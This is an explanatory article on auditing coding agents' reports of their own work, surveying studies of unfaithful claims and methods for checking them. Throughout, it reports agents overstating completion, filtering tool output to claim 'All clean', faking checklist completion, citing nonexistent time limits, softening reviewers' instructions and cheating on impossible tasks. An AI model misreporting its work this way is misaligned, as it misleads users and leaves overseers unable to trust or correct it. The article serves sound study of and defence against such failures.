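# Auditing a coding agent's report of its own work

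## What a coding agent reports and what it can be checked against

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work by reading and editing files and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. At the end of a task, the agent writes a work report, an account of what it did. This can be a final message, a progress record or the description of a proposed change. To audit the report, someone compares each claim in it (each statement that can be checked) with evidence of what happened.

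A language model only produces text, so a coding agent acts through tool calls. The model writes an instruction in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or run a command. The surrounding program, called the harness, executes it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly nine calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls were terminal commands.

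The model writes the final message the same way it writes everything before it. The harness does not compile the message from the log, so nothing guarantees that a sentence like "all tests pass" matches a test run.

### Repositories, diffs and tests

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to add a password-reset feature to a web application, with reset links that stop working after an hour. A repository stores the application's files and their history. Developers record changes in commits, each with its own identifier so that anyone can refer to that exact version. The diff between two versions lists exactly which lines were added, removed or changed.

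An agent usually works on a branch, a line of commits separate from the main version, and then pushes (uploads) the branch to a shared server. A pull request is a proposal to merge that branch into the main version. Its page shows the diff beside a description, and the agent often writes the description too.

A test suite is a set of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might create a reset link, move the clock forward two hours and check that the link fails. Continuous integration is a service that automatically builds the software and runs the suite whenever somebody pushes a change. A pass covers only the behaviour that the tests exercise.

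### Why the report became the main account

Programmers who write every line themselves have little need for a report on the code, but they are becoming rarer, at least among the people Baumann and colleagues studied. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and the share of these sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of data. The people studied were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Runs have also become long. InfoQ (2026) described an Anthropic set-up in which several agents work in cycles, with some runs taking up to four hours.

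Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent work live. They reviewed the work afterwards, through diffs, test results and change summaries. One looked over the agent's closing summary to check that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and most delegated small tasks, which are easier to review afterwards than a run of several hours.

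Other agents also read the reports. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and long tasks exceed it. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ called every new context window "amnesia". The agent that picks up the work learns what happened from the progress record left by an earlier session. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports it sampled. It also points out that once a false claim has passed review, nobody may check it again, because whoever continues the work reads the report and does not retrace the actions behind it.

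### Four things to compare a report with

An auditor can compare a report with the original request, the diff, the trajectory and the end state. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool result. The end state is the condition of the repository, the running software or an outside service after the agent stops.

The request establishes what the agent was asked to do. An auditor needs it to notice an omission, which is a gap in the work that the report doesn't mention. The request is not evidence that the agent did anything, and it is often vague. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions, describes an agent that took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. A request may also leave out qualities like accessibility, so an audit declares in advance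 which dimensions it will assess.

A coding agent's work can pass the tests without doing what the user requested. An engineer at Anthropic who ran several instances of Claude without supervision warned that the task verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written requirement and two example cases and asked them to build a working agent from scratch. Eleven of the builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged only 9.9 on hidden cases written to the same requirement.

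The diff shows which lines changed. It can confirm that the agent added an expiry check to the reset links, but not that the check works, that the agent ever ran it, or that anything happened outside the repository, such as in a database or on a server. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent trying to repair missing database tables added calls to a set-up routine and reported that the tables would now exist. The calls were visible in the diff, but the routine discarded every database instruction it received because each block of instructions began with a comment. The user met the same errors after restarting the server.

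Careful reading would have caught that one, but reading generally works less well than one might hope. Wang and colleagues had a model grade the source code of 50 deliveries without running them. Excluding the weakest builder, the average code grade differed little between deliveries that scored zero when run (44.2) and the rest (45.8).

The trajectory is the natural evidence for claims about actions because it records which commands ran, in what order and with what output. Wang and colleagues found six from-scratch builds in which these records contradicted the agent's final report. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run, which the diff alone could not have shown.

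A trajectory is limited as evidence because the agent chose what to run and how much of the output to keep. One agent in the collection of Yang and colleagues filtered the output of Biome, a code checker, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and then reported "All clean". Biome can print that "Checked" line alongside error messages, and a later check found a formatting error. The trajectory also includes the agent's own messages, which are further claims to be checked against the evidence in the tool results.

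The end state shows whether the reset link works today, but not whether the agent tested the link before reporting on it, or who made it work. The check also has to be run on the right version. Another agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to an older commit and the old process was still running. The end state may also be lost by the time of the audit. Yang and colleagues could not rebuild the original environments from the transcripts, and they left 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because the surviving records did not establish the state of the work.

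Checking one of their cases requires nearly all of this evidence. A user wanted an existing pull request brought up to date. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The merged code was genuine, and the trajectory contained both the passing tests and a successful push. But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to the main repository, so the pull request's page still showed conflicts. An auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the request with the end state.

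### Finished work and truthful reports

That agent failed at the task and also misreported its work. Either failure can occur without the other. An agent succeeds at a task if its work meets the request, and its report is faithful if the evidence supports the report's claims about the work.

| | Faithful report | Unfaithful report |
|---|---|---|
| **Work finished** | An agent installed a project's software packages and reported that this had created a lock file (a list of exact package versions). The record supported the claim (Yang and colleagues). | An agent created and committed four to-do files, then reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. The directory held 10 (Yang and colleagues). |
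| **Work unfinished** | Coding agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 final reports. The records contradicted none of them (Wang and colleagues). | An agent pushed a merge to the wrong repository, left the pull request in conflict and reported "Done" (Yang and colleagues). |

The lock file was only one step of a job. Whole jobs are harder to classify because a single report can contain ten accurate claims and a wrong one. The miscount mattered, though it seems trivial compared with the misdirected push, because the agent had written the wrong total into the project's status file, where an agent in a later session would have taken it as fact.

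A plugin for OpenCode, another coding agent, shows how little separates the two cells in the bottom row. The agent rebuilt the plugin, started it against a mock client (a stand-in for the real program) in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it "should start normally". It hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would say that initialization with a mock client took 19 milliseconds and that startup in OpenCode remains to be checked. The plugin would still hang, but the user would know that nobody had yet tried starting it in OpenCode.

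A passing test suite therefore doesn't show that the report is accurate, and Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators score the two separately. They also warn that if an evaluator only penalises false claims, the safest report is one that claims almost nothing. This probably partly explains the zero out of 21 in the table, since a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could conflict with the records. A good report includes the accomplishments it can support and states the gaps.

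### Contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim is contradicted when relevant evidence shows it is false, as the directory listing did with the 14 to-do files. It is unsupported when it goes beyond the evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose the password-reset agent reports that expired links no longer work. If the auditor opens a two-hour-old link and it still resets the password, the claim is contradicted. If the only evidence is a run that opened a link immediately after creating it, the claim is unsupported.

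Some claims are never confirmed or refuted. An agent working on silent audio playback reported, as the established cause, that a particular browser function produced a stream with no sound in it. Neither the agent's observations nor later diagnostics isolated that function, so the claim was a guess stated as a finding, though nobody showed it to be wrong. Yang and colleagues count both unsupported and contradicted claims as unfaithful, while Wang and colleagues count a report against the agent only when the records contradict it. The second rule will produce a lower figure from the same reports, and readers comparing the two studies should allow for that.

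Both groups require the evidence to fit the claim. If a report says the software passed its two example cases, Wang and colleagues do not count a later failure on a hidden case against it, because the report is still true. A claim can also be supported without a dedicated test. Yang and colleagues accepted the inference that an installation had created a lock file, although nobody had looked for the file, because a successful installation normally creates one. When the records needed to judge a claim are missing, they leave it unresolved rather than call it unfaithful.

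Neither verdict implies that the agent meant to deceive. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you think is false, and a mismatch between a sentence and a log doesn't prove that intent. Ordinary error would explain the miscounted files. Stopping early can also have a mundane cause. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window. When Tang and colleagues assigned causes to inaccurate self-reports in real sessions, 48% of the assignments were "cannot determine".

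The logs do not rule out deception, either. Qwen3.6, one of the models Wang and colleagues tested, declared its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving. One round earlier, it had received feedback that scored both example cases at 5 and reported no matching citations. That feedback contradicts the claim, but the record would look the same whether the model was careless or deceitful.

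## What agents misreport, how often, and why

Much of the evidence about false work reports comes from developers who objected to them. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 coding-agent sessions from two public sources, the SWE-chat logs and chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, processed each full session and described every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, the same model discarded episodes that the quoted messages did not support, leaving 16,118 of the original 29,896. Two human experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

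Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, less often than broken instructions (38.33%) and misread intentions (26.95%). In one case of inaccurate self-reporting, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the feature worked. The developer's next message contained a database error about a missing column. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when the conversation showed otherwise.

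Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these episodes per user message fell, while false self-reports made up a growing share of them. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents became less honest, because the share also grows when other problems decline faster. When Tang and colleagues looked at editor and terminal sessions separately, the rise was no longer statistically significant in either. False self-reports make up 26.66% of episodes in terminal sessions and 20.36% in editor sessions. Terminal sessions are also concentrated in the later months, so part of the rise probably reflects a shift toward using agents in the terminal.

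### The false claims themselves

Yang and colleagues reviewed the full transcripts behind 1,221 of these self-reporting annotations. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the fault or corrected it. They used the admission to identify the disputed claim, then checked the claim against the records to decide what was wrong with it. This left 297 cases containing 395 claims, 339 of which they could classify. Two authors sorted the claims independently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.757 (which discounts chance agreement; 1 is perfect).

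The table shows the share of the 339 claims in each of the four categories and eleven subtypes. Some claims have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overstated task success** (235, 69.3%) | Overstated completeness | 110 (32.4%) | Declares the whole job done or correct when a required part is missing |
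| | Overstated condition handling | 71 (20.9%) | Promises behaviour that fails under a condition the promise covers |
| | Intermediate results as functional proof | 56 (16.5%) | Treats a real edit or a partial check as proof that the feature works |
| **Misreported observations** (45, 13.3%) | Check outcomes | 21 (6.2%) | Reports a result that the check's output does not establish |
| | Action history | 13 (3.8%) | Misstates whether or when it did something, or what that changed |
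| | Quantities | 11 (3.2%) | Gives a wrong number or misreads a statistic |
| **Faulty technical explanations** (42, 12.4%) | Unsupported causes | 25 (7.4%) | Presents a guess as the established cause |
| | Incorrect technical rules | 17 (5.0%) | States a rule that the tool or code does not follow |
| **Misattributed evidence** (28, 8.3%) | Wrong object | 13 (3.8%) | Credits work on one feature or service to another |
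| | Wrong version | 12 (3.5%) | Credits work or results from one version to another |
| | Wrong source | 3 (0.9%) | Misstates where a piece of information came from |

In most of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had done real work but overstated it. One user wanted a web page to offer internet domains in a dropdown list. The agent changed a form and the server code behind it, built the project successfully and reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries directly in the list still used plain text boxes. A successful build only shows that the code compiles, so it could not have revealed the missing dropdowns.

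Another agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page's searches explicitly requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied. This is an overstated condition because the edit works only for callers that leave the limit unset. In the invented password-reset feature, an agent would make the same mistake if it reported "expired links no longer work" after adding the expiry check for links sent by email but not for links that an administrator creates.

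Passing tests did not prevent this kind of error. One agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes, which speed up lookups. Two tests comparing the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But when a table already had a key made of several columns, the agent's code stopped before creating the indexes. The tests had not covered such a table with its indexes missing.

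Wrong-version claims are rarer, but they can be very convincing because the evidence behind them is real, as with the health result that was for an older commit. In a similar case, an agent pushed a fix for a release process and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. The fix was on the branch but missing from the merged version.

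Mostly accurate reports can still contain smaller errors. One agent claimed to have added a tooltip, a short pop-up explanation, in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the supporting code. Another agent explained some missing output by claiming that a tool called Fractor does not print its closing message in a dry run, a trial that changes no files. The user then pasted in output from a dry run that included the message, which disproved the claim but did not explain why the original output was missing.

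Judging by these shares, claims of completeness deserve the most attention in an audit, followed by claims about behaviour under untested conditions. The exact percentages are less reliable because the sample is built from user challenges, and users notice a broken button more easily than a miscounted file or a bad explanation. The sample therefore probably contains too much overstated success relative to other kinds of misreport.

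### How often reports contain a false claim

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions to estimate how common unfaithful reports are without relying on complaints. They took one report from each session, excluding sessions without a usable report and reports outside the study's scope, which left 435 reports. One author compared every report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more.

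A smaller share of individual claims are false, because each report makes many claims. The researchers used 409 of the reports to evaluate FaithDetector, their automatic checker. Those reports contained 2,356 claims that the annotators could decide, nearly six per report. The counts above add up to at least 319 unfaithful claims, so at least one claim in eight was unfaithful. Most sentences in a report will be accurate, but a reader can't tell from the wording which ones are not.

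Developers seem to leave many of these claims unchallenged. Tang and colleagues' 22.58% amounts to about 3,600 episodes across 20,574 sessions, so developers visibly objected to a false self-report in at most 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues examined one report from each session and found a false claim in 37% of sessions. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in their agents and dates, but the gap is what one would expect if people mostly notice false claims when they see something break.

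Yang and colleagues present the 37% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general. SWE-chat covers only volunteers' public repositories, and work inside companies may differ. Abandoned sessions often leave no log, so failures may be under-represented. Claims that the annotators could not resolve also count as if nothing were wrong with them, which lowers the figure.

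### The cost of a challenged claim

For 286 of the admitted cases, Yang and colleagues traced everything the user and agent did about the disputed claim, from the first report to the last repair or check. This took a mean of 4.29 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent response and tool time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the means. The slowest tenth each took more than 32 minutes. The agent typically made 19 further tool calls. The recorded times exclude users' reading, thinking and testing between messages, so they understate the total time spent.

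Correcting the report about the misdirected pull request took effort because the agent also had to finish the job. When the user asked about the remaining conflicts, the agent inspected the branches and pushed again, this time to what looked like the right branch name, but the pull request did not change. The agent discovered its mistake only after that push. It then pushed the merge to the contributor's fork and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. In contrast, the agent recounted the miscounted to-do files within one exchange, but correcting the status file took another pull request.

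Users also expressed dissatisfaction more often, in 40.28% of messages in these cases compared with 17.90% in a random selection from other sessions. A language model labelled the emotion in the messages, and the researchers reviewed its labels. The rate was still 30.71% after the researchers excluded the messages that first raised the problem. Software that doesn't work annoys people even when an agent describes it honestly, so the false report can't explain all of the difference.

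### Training that rewards looking finished

Transcripts are weak evidence about why agents misreport. Tang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time, and for self-reporting episodes the usual answer was that the cause couldn't be determined from the log. The proposed explanations therefore rest mostly on other kinds of evidence.

One possible explanation for misreporting is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards favour correct code and replies that announce completion, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure. If the grader only runs tests, the accuracy of the final message doesn't affect the score. If the grader is a model that reads the message without inspecting the files, a confident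 account of unfinished work can score higher than an honest one.

Yang and colleagues point to two systems in which training favoured claims of success over success itself, though neither was a coding agent reporting on its work. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from a judging model without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant called SALMON began to append statements that its answers were helpful or perfect. The effect depends on the grader. In another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

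Yang and colleagues propose testing this directly by training coding agents with feedback on individual claims and comparing the results on fixed tasks. OpenAI has already tried a related approach. In April 2025, the nonprofit lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and defended the false claim when questioned. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI created training tasks that the model could not complete, some with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not. The company reported less deception from GPT-5 than from o3.

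That result supports the idea that rewards matter, though the two models differed in many other ways. The problem also persisted in the later GPT-5.6. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files, and three versions of that model falsely claimed a complete review in 28% to 44% of runs.

### Habits that carry over from training

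A model may also learn a habit in training and apply it where nobody is grading, which researchers call misgeneralisation. Ryan Greenblatt argues this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay about his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". He doubts that the models pursue apparent success as one coherent goal, and suspects a collection of habits that scored well in training, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

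In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not make the program interruptible or test the new code. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The agent's summary described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not.

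The ready admission suggests that the agent could have reported the gap without being asked, but a pointed question also prompts a model to re-examine the work. Greenblatt also noticed that the agents tended to skip parts that were harder and whose absence was less obvious. His theory predicts this, but inability would also explain it, because agents are most likely to fail on the hard parts. His evidence is his own experience with unusually long and difficult tasks, and he expects the problem to be milder in ordinary, closely supervised programming.

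The behaviour does turn up in ordinary programming. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) analysed 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub issue trackers and found that the most serious ones happened during routine tasks. One of the causes it lists is a tendency to put the appearance of success before correct execution. This is the pattern Greenblatt's essay describes, but the paper doesn't establish where it comes from.

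Experiments with explicit incentives come closer to a causal test. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents given neutral instructions with agents given instructions that pushed them towards a misleading report. Deception was more frequent among the pressured agents in all three kinds of task. In a coding example, the instructions demanded an immediate progress report and warned that the agent would be penalised for being honest about the unmodified code. The agent understood the defect but still overstated how much it had completed, based on limited test results.

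*AgentDecept* (2026) includes a less obvious example from a music-playlist task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions the user had requested but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. Everything it said about the additions could be true, so an auditor would need the original request to notice that the report left out the removals.

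Agents evidently adjust their reports to stated incentives. But everyday users rarely threaten them with penalties, and Smyth and colleagues found that most incomplete reviews were misleading even without any pressure in the prompt. Either the incentive comes from training, as Greenblatt believes, or some of the misleading reports have a simpler explanation.

### Failures the agent never saw

The simplest explanation for a false report is that the agent didn't know what had happened. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined agents whose tools had failed. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents either stated a value the tool had not returned or made up a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response clearly indicated the failure. Agents that received a clear error reported it honestly. Adding one sentence naming a failure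 state to the prompt cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten, but none of the nine production prompts the study audited contained such an instruction.

A silent failure also caused the missing database tables in Yang and colleagues' collection. Tang and colleagues found that faulty code and false self-reports occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. This is consistent with agents sincerely reporting that broken work is working, but also with agents covering up faults.

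Missing signals don't explain every false report, because agents sometimes claim success despite evidence of failure. Greenblatt had an agent prepare some new machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent told him the task was done. In a mailbox-cleaning task from *AgentDecept*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

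If honest confusion explained all the errors, some reports should undersell the work. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job. Yang and colleagues' cases can't show whether underselling is rare, since few users would challenge an agent for achieving more than it claimed. But if the errors in randomly sampled reports nearly all overstated the work, that would be strong evidence that ordinary error isn't the whole explanation.

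### Early stopping and claims from subagents

Some false completion claims begin when an agent stops work too early. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context. He suspects that training penalised long answers or cut off runs that exceeded the limit, which made finishing early safer. Opus 4.6 has room for a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), five times as many as its predecessor, but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000, so a lack of space can't be the only reason. When Smyth and colleagues used file sets that fitted within every model's context window, agents still left files unread in 67.9% of runs.

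Early stopping doesn't explain the false report, even where it explains the unfinished work, because an agent that stops halfway can say so. Greenblatt tried to make the agent finish by using a script that kept it running until it printed a statement that it had completed a checklist. Sometimes the agent printed the statement without completing the checklist. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 would cite time constraints that did not exist.

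That reviewer was a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts to do part of the work. The first agent usually receives a summary from the subagent, not the full record, and may pass the summary on as fact. In Yang and colleagues' case of the silent audio, a subagent offered a guess only as a possibility, and the main agent reported it as a finding.

Delegation also weakens the checks that agents run on themselves. Greenblatt found that agents sometimes gave their reviewers instructions that made the review less critical, and that reviewers believed misleading write-ups even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Relayed claims are more an additional source of errors than the underlying cause. Smyth and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 appears not to use subagents unless asked, yet it falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs.

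### What developers disclose about their own models

AI companies' system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, now treat false reports of work as a separate problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 24 July, presents it as better than Opus 4.8 at agentic coding.

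Newer models are not more honest on every measure. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This finding concerns a deployer's instructions, not spontaneous overclaiming, but every coding agent's input includes such instructions.

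Greenblatt is sceptical of the favourable results in such cards. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 led him to expect much better behaviour than he experienced. He acknowledges that his tasks are unusual, but also suspects that Anthropic fitted its models to its own measurements. He objects more generally to fixed test sets because misleading reports are most common on work near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with each release. A score on last year's tasks can therefore improve while the reports on this year's hardest tasks do not. He saw little progress where a card did report a hard case. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

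## Listing the claims and declaring the audit dimensions

Before checking anything, an auditor needs a list of the claims in the agent's report and a list of requirements and qualities to check regardless of what the agent reports. Checking the claims catches false statements, and the second list catches omissions. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) points out that code can lack a safeguard without any line of it being wrong. A program that uploads files to cloud storage still works if it never turns on access logging, and an agent could describe that program accurately without mentioning logs.

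### The password-reset report

The invented password-reset feature now needs some detail. The developer has shortened the life of a reset link from an hour to 30 minutes and asks the agent to add password reset for all account types. The agent finishes and makes six claims:

- A: It added the reset form and the endpoint, which is the server address that receives the form's data.
- B: It updated the README, the file that introduces a project to its users.
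- C: All 48 tests pass.
- D: Reset links expire after 30 minutes.
- E: The endpoint is rate-limited, so it refuses a sender who makes too many requests.
- F: The form is accessible, so people with disabilities can use it.

### Splitting the report into claims

A sentence can contain more than one claim. Claim A needs two checks, because the agent may have built the form without the endpoint. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models in six separate roles check another agent's finished work. One role breaks the agent's account into small statements that a check could prove false. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the list. Yang and colleagues also merge repeated statements of the same fact, and they leave out general explanations of how a tool works unless the agent is diagnosing a problem in the task.

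Each claim then has up to six parts. This is how claim D divides:

| Part | Question for the auditor | Claim D |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What is the claim about? | Reset links |
| Action | What did the agent do, or what is now true? | The links stop working |
| Scope | How much does the claim cover? | Every reset link, since the agent named no exception |
| Conditions | When does it hold? | Once 30 minutes have passed |
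| Revision | Which version of the code does it concern? | Not stated |
| Cited evidence | Which record does the agent point to? | None |

One part of a claim can be wrong while the others are right. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a card on a model-selection screen to show the reason for an error. The agent reported that the reason would now appear in the card, but it had edited the wrong object, a list on the Settings page. Another agent reported that a function removed certain sessions from a list before displaying it. The agent had written the filter and the recorded tests passed, but the claim was false because it left out a condition. When the latest commit contained a saved checkpoint, the function returned before collecting the information the filter needed.

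The auditor should copy the agent's exact wording into the list of claims, since a paraphrase can remove the error. One agent reported that a page's list had "infinite scroll", but it loaded more entries only when the user pressed a "Load more" button. An auditor who had written down "long lists load in stages" would have found the claim supported.

Some claims also rest on others. If the agent's only ground for claim D is a passing test of link expiry, D depends on C. Sun and colleagues rank the results of a check from refuted, the lowest, through unverified and partial to verified. A dependent claim takes the lowest rank in its chain:

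$$v(c) = \min\left(v_{\text{loc}}(c),\ \min_{c'} v(c')\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{loc}}(c)$ is the result of $c$'s own checks, and $c'$ runs over the claims that $c$ relies on. The rule doesn't apply to the final outcome, because a bad argument for a result doesn't make the result false. Even if C fails, the auditor can open a reset link after 31 minutes and judge D directly.

### Tracing a claim to its evidence

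For a short report, a table is enough to match claims with evidence. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for reviewing research through its code, gives each claim a row with its evidence, a caveat and a status. In one sample row, the claim that a method works in real 5G networks is marked "unsupported" because the project contains no deployment scripts or traces.

Long runs need more structure, because the evidence for a single claim may be spread over a test run, the patch that it tested and the file that the patch changed. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, turn the recording of an agent's session into a graph, a set of nodes joined by labelled links called edges. They build it in three layers:

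1. A fixed program parses the transcript into Trace Records, which preserve the messages, tool calls and results in order.
2. A language model groups these into Evidence Nodes, such as a command together with its output. Files, patches and plots get nodes of their own.
3. The model then groups Evidence Nodes into Workflow Nodes, which are phases of the work such as planning, inspecting, validating or making a claim.

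There are six kinds of edge. A step *uses* or *produces* a file, a test run checks a change (*checked_by*), and a finding *supports* a claim. The other two, *frames* and *informs*, connect a requirement or evidence to the later work it shaped. An auditor starts at the claim and follows the edges backwards. For claim D, the path should lead to a run in which a link grew older than 30 minutes, and from there to the code the run exercised. If no such path exists, the auditor has found a gap in the evidence before running anything.

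Kim and colleagues tried this on a session in which GPT-5.5, working in Codex, added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function had to find a shortest path that visits given points in order. After its first version passed its tests, the agent looked at how the library's existing functions treat missing points, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final status mentioned one passing run, but a reviewer could see in the graph that the first run had covered the order of visits and the later test had covered the safeguard.

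Only the Trace Records come from a fixed procedure. The language model decides which records belong together and what supports what, and it can get this wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an "audit aid" and keep the original records one click away. Their evidence is two worked examples. They did not measure whether reviewers catch more false claims with the graph, or whether processing the same session twice produces the same graph.

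Two related systems address parts of this problem. *Soei* (2026) attaches a confidence value and a list of supporting events to every edge it infers, so a reviewer can tell which edges are guesses. In *VeriGraph* (2026), a data-analysis agent builds the graph as it works and can attach a claim only to an artifact that already exists. This rules out claims with no evidence, but not claims that overstate their evidence. For example, the agent that reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output had a real line of output to support its claim.

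### Acceptance questions and reports that carry their evidence

Once the auditor has found the evidence for a claim, they still have to judge whether it is enough. Yang and colleagues propose one question for each of the four kinds of false claim they identified:

- For a claim of success, which required outcome has the agent established, and under what conditions? Claims D, E and F need this question.
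- For a reported observation, what does the record actually show? For claim C, the auditor should read the complete test output, including any skipped tests, and not just the summary line.
- For work on a particular file or version, does the evidence belong to that file and that version? For claims A and B, the changes have to be in the commit that the agent delivered.
- For an explanation, what rules out the other possible causes? None of the six claims offers an explanation, so this question doesn't arise here.

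Yang and colleagues recommend asking these questions routinely, even when nothing looks wrong, and spending the most effort on claims that determine what people merge, deploy or build on. In one sampled report, the agent got a count wrong, but its comparison of directories was still usable. A mistake in claim D or E could let an attacker into somebody's account, so those two deserve more time than the test count in C.

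An agent could answer much of this in its own report. Yang and colleagues suggest that whenever an agent claims that work is complete or that something works, it should name the file or revision, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim and whatever remains unverified. Claim D might then show the reader what the agent checked and what to check next: "At the delivered commit, the server refused an emailed reset link after 31 minutes (test output attached). I have not tried links for other account types."

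Progress records passed between sessions would follow the same pattern, listing established results and their evidence separately from pending checks. When an agent corrects a claim, it should name the claim, keep the part that the evidence supports and state the remaining work. For example, the agent that wrongly counted a button among seven places with a new tooltip should still list the places it did update and flag the button.

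To reward this kind of report, Yang and colleagues suggest giving an evaluator three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it faithfully and one that hedges everything. The three should differ only in their mark for reporting. These are proposals, and nobody has yet tested how such reports affect readers' decisions.

Even a report with evidence attached needs an outside check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends verifying a claim by observing the system that holds the relevant state. For a claim about a reset link, for example, that system is the running server.

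### Declaring a dimension

An audit dimension is a quality that the auditor commits to checking, such as security. To declare one, the auditor writes down when it applies, its criteria, the evidence each criterion requires, who or what will judge, and which verdicts are possible.

The auditor should declare the audit dimensions before reading the agent's report, because the report would influence what they look for. Sun and colleagues enforce this order in software. One model in their system writes the acceptance criteria from the original request and some basic data about the starting state. It is never given the agent's actions, answer or files, so the agent can't narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass".

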